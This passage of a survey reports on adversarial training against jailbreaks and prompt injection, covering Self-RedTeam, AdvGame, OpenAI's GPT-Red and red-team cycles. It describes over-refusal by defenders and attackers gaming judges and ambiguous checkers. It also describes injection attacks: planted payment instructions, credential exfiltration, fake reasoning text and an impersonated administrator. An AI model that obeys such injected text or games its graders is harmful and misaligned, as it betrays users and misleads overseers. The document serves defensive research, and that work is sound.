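The seeds were 26,000 plain requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the seeds, and the defender received the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues also mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers to preserve conversational quality. Without this fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions fell from 37% to 21%. With it, the win rate was 38%.

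The table compares self-play with defender-only training, which used the same reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but no attacker. Each cell gives the percentage of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer from the original model, the defender-only model, and the self-play model. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of role-play jailbreaks that tell the model it has no restrictions.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
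|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 |

Both methods made every model safer. Self-play beat defender-only training by 4.5 to 13.3 points on WildJailbreak, but it did better on HarmBench for only two of the four models, and on DAN for none. On the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest, another benchmark, self-play was ahead for all four models, but only by 0.8 to 5.5 points. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part of the dataset, so of these four tests, self-play had its largest advantage on the one closest to its training data.

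The defender-only models also seem to have trained only on plain requests, since the attacker was the model that rewrote the seeds. If so, self-play may have done better partly because its defender trained on rewritten prompts, whether or not the attacker was improving.

Liu and colleagues then attacked the Qwen models with methods that adjust to the target's answers. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51%, for example from 21.8% to 10.8% on the largest model. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of the goals, down from 76% to 88%. The defenders had trained on single prompts, so long conversations were a harder test. The researchers give no defender-only results for these attacks, so it is unclear how much self-play contributed.

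Self-play caused little over-refusal. All four models answered slightly more of the harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Compliance with harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks fell by 1 to 5 points.

### Two models with different aims

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

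They also object to zero-sum rewards. If an attacker gets the defender to produce gibberish, the defender has failed, so in a zero-sum game the attacker wins. The attacker could then learn to confuse the defender without finding any way to obtain harmful help. AdvGame gives the players these aims instead:

| Seed | The defender's aim | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect the request | Get the defender to comply |
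| Harmless | Comply with the request | Get the defender to deflect |

A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects, so it no longer helps the attacker. To deflect well, the defender has to offer safe information related to the request. If asked how to make explosives, for example, it might explain why mines use them under strict controls. The judge is instructed to rate a flat refusal well below such an answer, whereas Self-RedTeam gives refusals of harmful prompts the highest score.

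At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a seed, and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then compares these two answers to decide which version was the better attack. The attacker and defender then train with DPO on their winning and losing texts. To make training more stable, the models that write the prompts and answers use a moving average of the weights from recent steps.

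Paulus and colleagues trained models based on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against each model and used fixed prompts for the other tests. The table gives percentages, and lower is better except in the last two rows.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
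| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| XSTest questions answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

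AdvGame greatly reduced the success of PAIR and TAP, which, like its own attacker, generate fluent prompts. It helped less against GCG, which generates gibberish prompts that Paulus and colleagues did not set out to defend against. This is what one would expect if robustness extends mainly to attacks that resemble those the training attacker can generate.

The DAN result on Llama does not fit this explanation. The DAN role-plays are also fluent text, and anyone can find them online, yet they still worked 42% of the time. Llama also refused about 30% of the harmless jailbreak-like requests. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama-based attacker was weaker than the Qwen-based one and produced too few convincing harmless prompts for the defender to learn from.

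The comparison with Self-RedTeam can't isolate the effect of separate models or the new rewards, because the two methods also differed in compute and judge size. AdvGame could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four GPUs. AdvGame's judges had 32 or 70 billion parameters, and Self-RedTeam's judge, WildGuard, had 7 billion. Paulus and colleagues also trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam. It answered 72.8% of the harmless jailbreak-like requests, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their version, using a different judge.

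### How much the attacker's learning adds

Paulus and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments by training a Qwen defender against an attacker that learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. They also removed other parts of the method one at a time. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
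|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| With a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| With a judge that scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an attacker that keeps learning halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak compared with a fixed attacker. But training against the fixed attacker still produced more than 80% of the total improvement on every test. Changing the judge or removing the averaged weights worsened the results far more than keeping the attacker fixed, so the quality of the feedback and the stability of training mattered more here than whether the attacker learned. The results cover one 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger defender might gain more from an attacker that improves with it.

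None of these variants isolates the effect of shared weights or of zero-sum rewards. The closest is a version of AdvGame that keeps the separate models and new rewards but trains on numerical scores, much as Self-RedTeam does. Attack success rates against it were 14.9% on HarmBench (16.8% for Self-RedTeam), 22.3% on WildJailbreak (41.1%) and 31.7% on DAN (36.3%). The separate models and new rewards may therefore help, but they probably do not explain most of AdvGame's advantage.

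### When attacks collapse into one type

An attacker gets the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for finding a new one, so it may use the same trick for every seed. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 of the attacker's prompts into 35 known jailbreak tactics. GPT-4o put 86.3% of them under a single tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed story or context. The seeds were varied, but that alone did not prevent the repetition.

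In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of prompts. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. This number would be 1 if every prompt used the same tactic and 4 if the prompts were spread evenly over four. A changing defender therefore made the attacks more varied, as the game with patches suggests.

Even so, five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacks. A measure of differences in meaning between attacks was also only about 4% higher than for the untrained model. Self-play seems to have preserved variety more than it increased it. This fits the weak results on DAN, since a defender learns little about tactics its attacker rarely uses.

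### Invalid attacks and mistaken judges

An attacker can also win by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. The defender will be right to refuse, but a judge that checks only the seed will count this as over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's label fell to about 60%.

Self-RedTeam discourages such rewrites by adding a reward for keeping the label. AdvGame is stricter, because an unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one and the defender does not train on unfaithful prompts. Both methods still rely on a model to judge whether a prompt is faithful.

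Either player may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When Paulus and colleagues used a judge that scored each answer separately, both players earned higher rewards on the validation data than with a judge that compared two answers. But the defender was much less safe on independent tests, so a developer who looked only at rewards would have chosen the worse defender. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which the researchers took as a warning of the same problem.

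The remedies are a stronger judge, direct comparisons between answers, and tests scored by a different judge. Liu and colleagues ran such a test by training Qwen 2.5 7B with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and evaluating it with their usual methods. It did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 safety measures. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one particular judge, though the two judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

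### Players that refuse

When one model plays both roles, the defender's tendency to refuse can carry over to the attacker. During Llama 3.1's self-play training, the attacker refused to write an attack in about 25% of its outputs, while the Qwen models almost never refused. Starting from a version of Llama with its refusals removed cut the rate to about 7%. Paulus and colleagues used such a model as the separate attacker in their Llama experiments.

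A defender that refuses too much is the more serious problem because it can look very safe. In one AdvGame run that used numerical scores, DAN prompts succeeded against Llama 0.3% of the time, but the model answered only 45.6% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Harmless seeds are the main remedy, but they did not prevent over-refusal in this run.

Private reasoning before each answer can also help. After self-play, Llama answered 52.8% of the harmless jailbreak-like requests without it and 85.2% with it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93.6%.

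Both groups also tested targeted LAT, which was safer on some measures but refused more often. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LAT cut the success rate of DAN prompts on Llama 3.1 to 1.0%, compared with 21.3% for Self-RedTeam, but the LAT model answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions. Paulus and colleagues found that a published LAT model based on Llama 3 resisted every DAN prompt and answered 62.0% of those questions.

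Earlier studies had also differed on how much LAT makes a model refuse. Here both groups used the same questions, so the gap between 0.4% and 62.0% suggests that refusal depends on the training as well as on the difficulty of the test.

### From chatbots to agents

Liu's and Paulus's groups both studied chatbots, so their results do not show whether self-play protects an agent that reads emails or uses tools. An attacker training against such an agent would write text that the agent reads while working for someone else. The judge could also check what the agent did, such as whether it forwarded a file, which may be easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

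*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections against a fixed defender. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang et al., 2025) used a population of models in adversarial training against prompt injection. A population can help reduce circling, because a defender that faces many attackers is less likely to forget an old attack. OpenAI has also trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and used it in developing GPT-5.6.

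## OpenAI's GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections against AI agents, such as assistants that read a user's email or edit code. OpenAI announced it in July 2026, about a week after releasing GPT-5.6 (in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna). The project used far more computation than the self-play experiments by Liu's and Paulus's groups. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say it used roughly as much as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

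### Two stages of training

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, by self-play against a population of defenders. It then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a fixed attacker and did not take part in the self-play, its results do not directly test self-play as a way to train a defender.

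OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), points out that using separate models also has the benefit of keeping GPT-Red's skills out of the products the company releases.

OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Any difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 therefore reflects several generations of attackers and every other change OpenAI made in between. Wallace and colleagues report no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, a comparison that would have isolated the attacks' effect.

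### What the attacker may change

In one published example, a user asks an agent to write an agenda for a youth flag-football camp, and the agent searches the web for ideas. GPT-Red controls one piece of text in the search results and uses it to try to get the agent to add an instruction for parents to send their fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 copied the payment instruction into the agenda, but GPT-5.6 identified the text as malicious and ignored it.

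GPT-Red works under similar limits in every task. It may change only a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a small set of unimportant files, such as downloaded market reports. It may not change privileged files, such as the file containing a user's standing instructions for the agent. Without these limits, an attacker could rewrite everything the agent reads and would always win, so the defender would learn nothing useful.

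GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It can also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. After each test, it may receive a record of everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it still gets more feedback than most outside attackers would.

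Programs and language models then check whether the attack is valid. For example, it may have to match the format of a real tool response or stay below a certain length. An invalid attack receives no reward. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged these checks highly effective, but they don't give an error rate.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

Writing thousands of realistic attack scenarios by hand would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues adapted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. They interrupted an agent partway through a task and let GPT-Red edit something the agent was about to read. Adding new kinds of tasks to ordinary training therefore also provides new attack scenarios.

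The tasks for indirect injections, which arrive in material the agent reads, include web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and calls to any other functions a developer provides. GPT-Red also trained on images, where it could alter a limited region of a web page shown in a screenshot, such as a banner advertisement, or replace a picture in a set of search results. A replacement picture had to keep the facts needed for the user's task, because otherwise the defender could fail without following any injected instruction.

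In a direct injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" gives the highest priority to OpenAI's own system message, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. For example, a system message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and a program can check whether the PIN appears in the answer.

However, automatic checks can reward an attacker for exploiting an ambiguous rule. In one case, a rule forbade the defender to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation and rewarded the attacker. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often used tricks of this kind.

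The third group of tasks covers jailbreaks, written either as a single message or over several turns of conversation.

### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, including the conversation and files so far, and one defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside address.
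3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The validity checks run, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. The system works out a reward for each player.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

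GPT-Red can write and run code during the third step, so it can test many variants of an attack at once. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared revising one attack repeatedly with making the same number of independent attempts. Revision succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

For indirect injections, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted instruction. The defender has to ignore that instruction and also complete the user's task, so if it abandons the task whenever it sees anything suspicious, it beats the attacker but misses part of its own goal. This discourages over-refusal without the harmless seeds that the chatbot experiments relied on.

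The system has to check what the defender did as well as what it told the user. In one example, an earlier model ran a command to upload the user's credentials and then correctly answered a question about Apple's accounts, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

Jailbreaks have no planted action to check for, so a grader scores how close the model's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it, and another rejects attacks that don't look like something a real user might write.

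### Frozen attackers and single defenders

Paulus and colleagues had found that training against a fixed attacker could give most of the benefit of training against one that learns. Wallace and colleagues studied the same question, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender and direct injections as the attacks. They compared a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

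The middle condition separates the benefit of testing drafts from the benefit of learning. But the experiment covers only direct injections, and nobody ran the same comparison at GPT-Red's scale.

Self-play also produced better attackers. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker did not seem to forget old skills as the defender changed. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack.

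A single defender caused a similar problem even when it kept learning. In preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, pushed the attacker to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

Wallace and colleagues checked for this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying each successful attack on the eight defenders it had not targeted. Many attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. This supports the explanation, but it is not a controlled comparison between training against nine defenders and training against one.

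### GPT-Red as an attacker

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The company Gray Swan AI ran the contest, and OpenAI employees were among the researchers. OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

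Self-play explains only part of the gap between 84% and 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote attacks without testing them, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, so its lead over GPT-5.5 when both have the same tools is the best measure of what its training added.

Wallace and colleagues took scenarios that each came with a human-written attack, removed that attack, and had GPT-Red write another. The human figure of 13% therefore appears to describe individual attacks from the contest, not what a determined team could achieve against GPT-5.1 with unlimited attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

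GPT-Red found one kind of attack that was new to its developers. It wrote text that resembled the target's private reasoning, and the target acted on this text as if it were its own conclusion. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that researchers outside OpenAI came up with a very similar attack at around the same time. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found the attack before the researchers first described it publicly, and has added an acknowledgement of their work to its paper.

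Two further tests used more realistic targets. An AI agent called Vendy ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices through a chat channel. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of Vendy and then attacked the real one by posing as an administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

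The other target was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios where the attacker tried to steal data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

### GPT-5.6 at increasing distances from its training

OpenAI kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training to test how well the improvement extended to attacks the model hadn't trained on. It sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 still learned to code, but it did not train on prompt injections in coding tasks.

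| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The particular tasks | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | The scenarios and goals | 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | The scenarios and the attackers | None succeeded |
| The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | The strength of the attacks | Robustness of 50% to 89% across these last three tests |
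| Held-out datasets | The tasks and scenarios | |
| Agentic coding | The task domain | |

The 3.77% figure comes from the system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It is an average per attempt, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at such a rate, many attacks still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

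The coding result is evidence of transfer to a new task domain, which none of the latent adversarial training studies tested. Robustness on the held-out sets rose during GPT-5.6's training, although the model never saw those attacks. This is better evidence than a comparison with an older model, which would differ in many other ways. But GPT-5.6 trained on many other tasks at the same time, so some of the rise could have come from those.

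GPT-5.6's perfect result on human attacks is only a modest improvement if about 13% of those attacks worked on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 improved far more on direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning, withstanding 95.9% of them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

### Why the figures differ

The two tests select their attacks differently, so the same model can fail on 0.05% of attacks in one and on up to half in the other. The lower figure, the per-attempt rate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), counts every query to the defender, including weak early drafts that GPT-Red abandoned. The higher figure comes from the stronger half of the training attacks, which contains only attacks that had already worked well on some defender.

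Both of OpenAI's results could describe one model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose GPT-Red makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 have no chance of working and the other 100 each have a 38% chance. About 38 attempts succeed, or 3.8% of the total. If a tester keeps only the 100 strong attacks, the same model withstands just about 62% of them. OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

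The setting also matters. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user, and the system message usually states the forbidden behaviour. An agent reading a long web page or file has to notice on its own that one sentence is an instruction from a stranger, while still using the rest of the text. GPT-5.6 also had no adversarial training in one of the held-out domains.

Grading errors account for some of the remaining failures. Wallace and colleagues warn that ambiguous tasks and wrong labels sometimes keep every model below 100%. OpenAI had revised its direct-injection tasks to remove ambiguity, so the 0.05% should contain fewer such errors. The contest test also left out the other safeguards used with the model in real products, which would stop some of the attacks that succeeded.

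### Tests with attacks from outside OpenAI

In most of these tests, GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, so attacks from other sources are a better test for failures that GPT-Red would not find.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes such a test, using a benchmark of injection attacks from Gray Swan. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's own figure. But within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 was therefore hardly more robust than its predecessor on this benchmark.

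The three versions of GPT-5.6 also come out in the opposite order on the two tests:

| Model | GPT-Red in the contest scenarios, per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models are about equally robust by OpenAI's measure, with Luna slightly ahead, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Luna succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Sol. Training against GPT-Red may have evened out the models' robustness to GPT-Red but not their robustness to other attacks. Differences in counting could also contribute, but they are unlikely to reverse the whole ranking.

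Anthropic competes with OpenAI and, according to TechFeed, helped to develop the benchmark. But OpenAI's own test with Gray Swan's attacks gave an even worse result for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026 succeeded against Sol 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The difference from the 20.0% in Anthropic's test is probably due to the choice of attacks, since TechFeed reports that Anthropic's test used 1,130.

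According to the same system card, OpenAI continued to train against GPT-Red for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, and Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra only 8.5% of the time. Robustness to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This time the improvement extended to attacks that didn't come from GPT-Red, but training against GPT-Red may not be the only cause, because Astra is also a more capable model and had other new safety training.

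OpenAI also says that training against GPT-Red did not weaken GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but Wallace and colleagues publish no scores for either claim. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because OpenAI does not release GPT-Red.

### Attacks and settings with less training

GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that unfold over several turns, and GPT-5.6's jailbreak results reflect this. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with attackers that adapt during a conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the gains against prompt injection did not carry over to these attacks. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it was still changing the test.

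Sol also failed badly in a test that resembles prompt injection but has an unfamiliar setting. For the Astra system card, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board. Messages on the board urged any agent that read them to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of samples, although it had withstood more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

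## How red-team and blue-team cycles are organised

Developers expect surprises like GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the simulated message board, so they attack and repair their systems repeatedly before and after release. How much anyone can trust the result depends on who does each part of the work and which attacks they hold back until the end.

### One finding, from attack to retest

Companies divide the work differently, but a full cycle has seven steps.

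| Step | Who usually does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and threat model | Safety and product staff | A list of what the attacker may change and what counts as a failure |
| Attack | Staff, contractors, outside researchers, government testers or models | Records of attempts |
| Grade | A program or model, with people checking | Confirmed failures and their severity |
| Group by cause | The red and blue teams together | A short list of weaknesses |
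| Repair | Engineers who work on training, classifiers or the product | A changed model or system |
| Check for side effects | An evaluation team | Results on ordinary work and harmless requests |
| Attack again | People or models that have not seen the repair | New failures, or evidence that they are hard to find |

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that books hotels for travellers. Before testing, the team agrees that the attacker can write the text of one hotel listing but cannot change the traveller's messages or the assistant's standing instructions. An attack succeeds if the assistant makes a booking the traveller did not ask for. Agreeing on these rules stops the red team from counting every odd reply as a success and the blue team from dismissing real failures as out of scope.

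A red-teamer then writes a hotel listing that poses as a notice from the traveller's employer. In 12 of 40 attempts, the assistant books that hotel at twice the price of the one requested. The red-teamer could work for the company or come from outside. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes developers using internal teams, bug bounties that pay researchers for reporting exploits, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* recommends giving government testers unreleased safeguards and versions of a model with different levels of protection. Comparing these versions can show which layer stopped an attack.

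A program grades the attempts by comparing each booking with the request. A person reads the 12 apparent successes and finds that two of the requests were so vague that the expensive hotel was a reasonable choice. The success rate is therefore 10 in 40, or 25%. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts in this way, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

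Two other red-teamers have reported a restaurant review that posed as a message from the traveller's manager and an invoice that posed as a new company policy. All three failures might happen because the assistant believes what a text claims about its author. To check, the team removes the claim from the hotel listing and leaves everything else unchanged. The attack's success rate falls from 25% to 3%, which supports the explanation. If the rate hadn't changed, training the assistant to distrust fake notices would have addressed the wrong problem.

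The causes of failures are often hard to find. During Claude 4's training, Anthropic found that the models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, but it did not initially know why, or which fixes would work beyond the scenarios it had identified. Searching for broader patterns from the start can help locate the cause. Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming method, for example, looks for categories of user query that reliably make a model behave out of character.

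The blue team has three kinds of repair to choose from:

- It can train the assistant on listings that impersonate an employer, with the requested booking as the right response. This could correct the cause, but it takes time and may change other behaviour.
- It can add a classifier that blocks suspicious listings. This is quicker, but the assistant behind the classifier remains as gullible as before.
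- It can change the system so that the traveller has to confirm any booking above the expected price. This works however the attacker words the listing, but only against attacks that raise the price.

The team adds the confirmation step immediately and saves the training examples for the next model. Anthropic similarly combined several measures when pre-launch tests showed that its computer-use tool could help spammers. *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that the company developed new ways to detect misuse and an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

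An evaluation team gives the retrained assistant 100 legitimate requests that mention corporate rates. It refuses 9 of them, while the old version refused 2. The blue team adds more harmless examples, which reduces the refusals to 3. Anthropic's classifiers for screening a model's inputs and outputs needed a similar correction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%, and the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

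After the repair, the team repeats the original 40 attempts, and none succeeds. A new red-teamer, who knows the scope but has not seen the repair or the earlier attacks, then tries 40 listings with different pretexts. Five work, so the team grades these failures, looks for their cause and starts another repair.

### Keeping the final test separate

The two results for the hotel assistant, 0 in 40 and 5 in 40, measure different things. Repeating old attacks shows whether a known failure has come back, so developers have good reason to automate these tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* describes a process in which open-ended red-teaming leads to automated evaluations. But the assistant may have learned a shortcut that works only on the listings used in its repair, so the final test needs attacks that were not used in the repair.

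Developers should also split the attacks into training and test sets by cause or method. If three fake notices from an employer go into training, a fourth is too similar to serve as a final test.

Even a properly separated test becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly. Suppose 20 candidate repairs all leave the true attack success rate at 20%, and the team tests each on 100 held-out attempts. The luckiest candidate will typically score about 12% or 13%, although it is no better than the others. If the team chooses a repair based on this result, it needs another set of attacks to measure how well that repair works.

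In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore safe behaviour in a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. Sol could test its repairs on 338 questions any number of times, but another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen a final repair. On the hidden questions, the number of judgments that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1 out of 663.

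However, judgments that the model had refused a harmless request rose from 0 to 25 out of 348. This 7.2-percentage-point increase exceeded the five-point limit that Skye and Eam had set for candidates. The hidden test therefore revealed over-refusal that the development test had not ruled out. Both tests took their questions from the same two benchmarks, so even the hidden test measured little more than robustness to new samples from them.

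### Human red teams and public contests

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of large-scale human red-teaming. The Anthropic researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks in open-ended conversations. At each turn, the model generated two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model that scores how harmless a reply is.

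They then used the preference model in two ways to make replies less harmful. One method generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful, and the other used the preference model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested a plain language model and one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models had up to 52 billion parameters.

Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Models whose output was chosen from 16 replies were very hard to attack, but often because they gave evasive answers. The workers wrote new attacks for each model, so these results do not depend on replaying old prompts. But about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the set of attacks was probably less varied than its size suggests.

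Public contests can recruit a wider range of attackers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a one-week contest on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants logged more than 300,000 interactions, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. Some of these teams found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests with little modification. Anthropic used the results to test and strengthen its classifiers.

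Gray Swan's contests cover several companies' models at once, which makes the models easier to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025, separate from the one OpenAI rebuilt for GPT-Red. Participants tried 1.8 million times to inject instructions into 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of those attempts made an agent break its rules. The researchers turned some of the successful attacks into a benchmark.

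A contest benefits from outsiders who don't share the developer's assumptions about where the weaknesses are, but participants have little reason to look for failures that earn no prize. Developers can also train on attacks once they have access to them, so new contests are a better check than reusing an old benchmark.

The results also depend on what the organisers count as a success. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. CNAS points out that testers still found jailbreaks that were not universal. A malicious user who needs the answer to one question may not need a method that also works on the other seven.

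### Google's and OpenAI's agents

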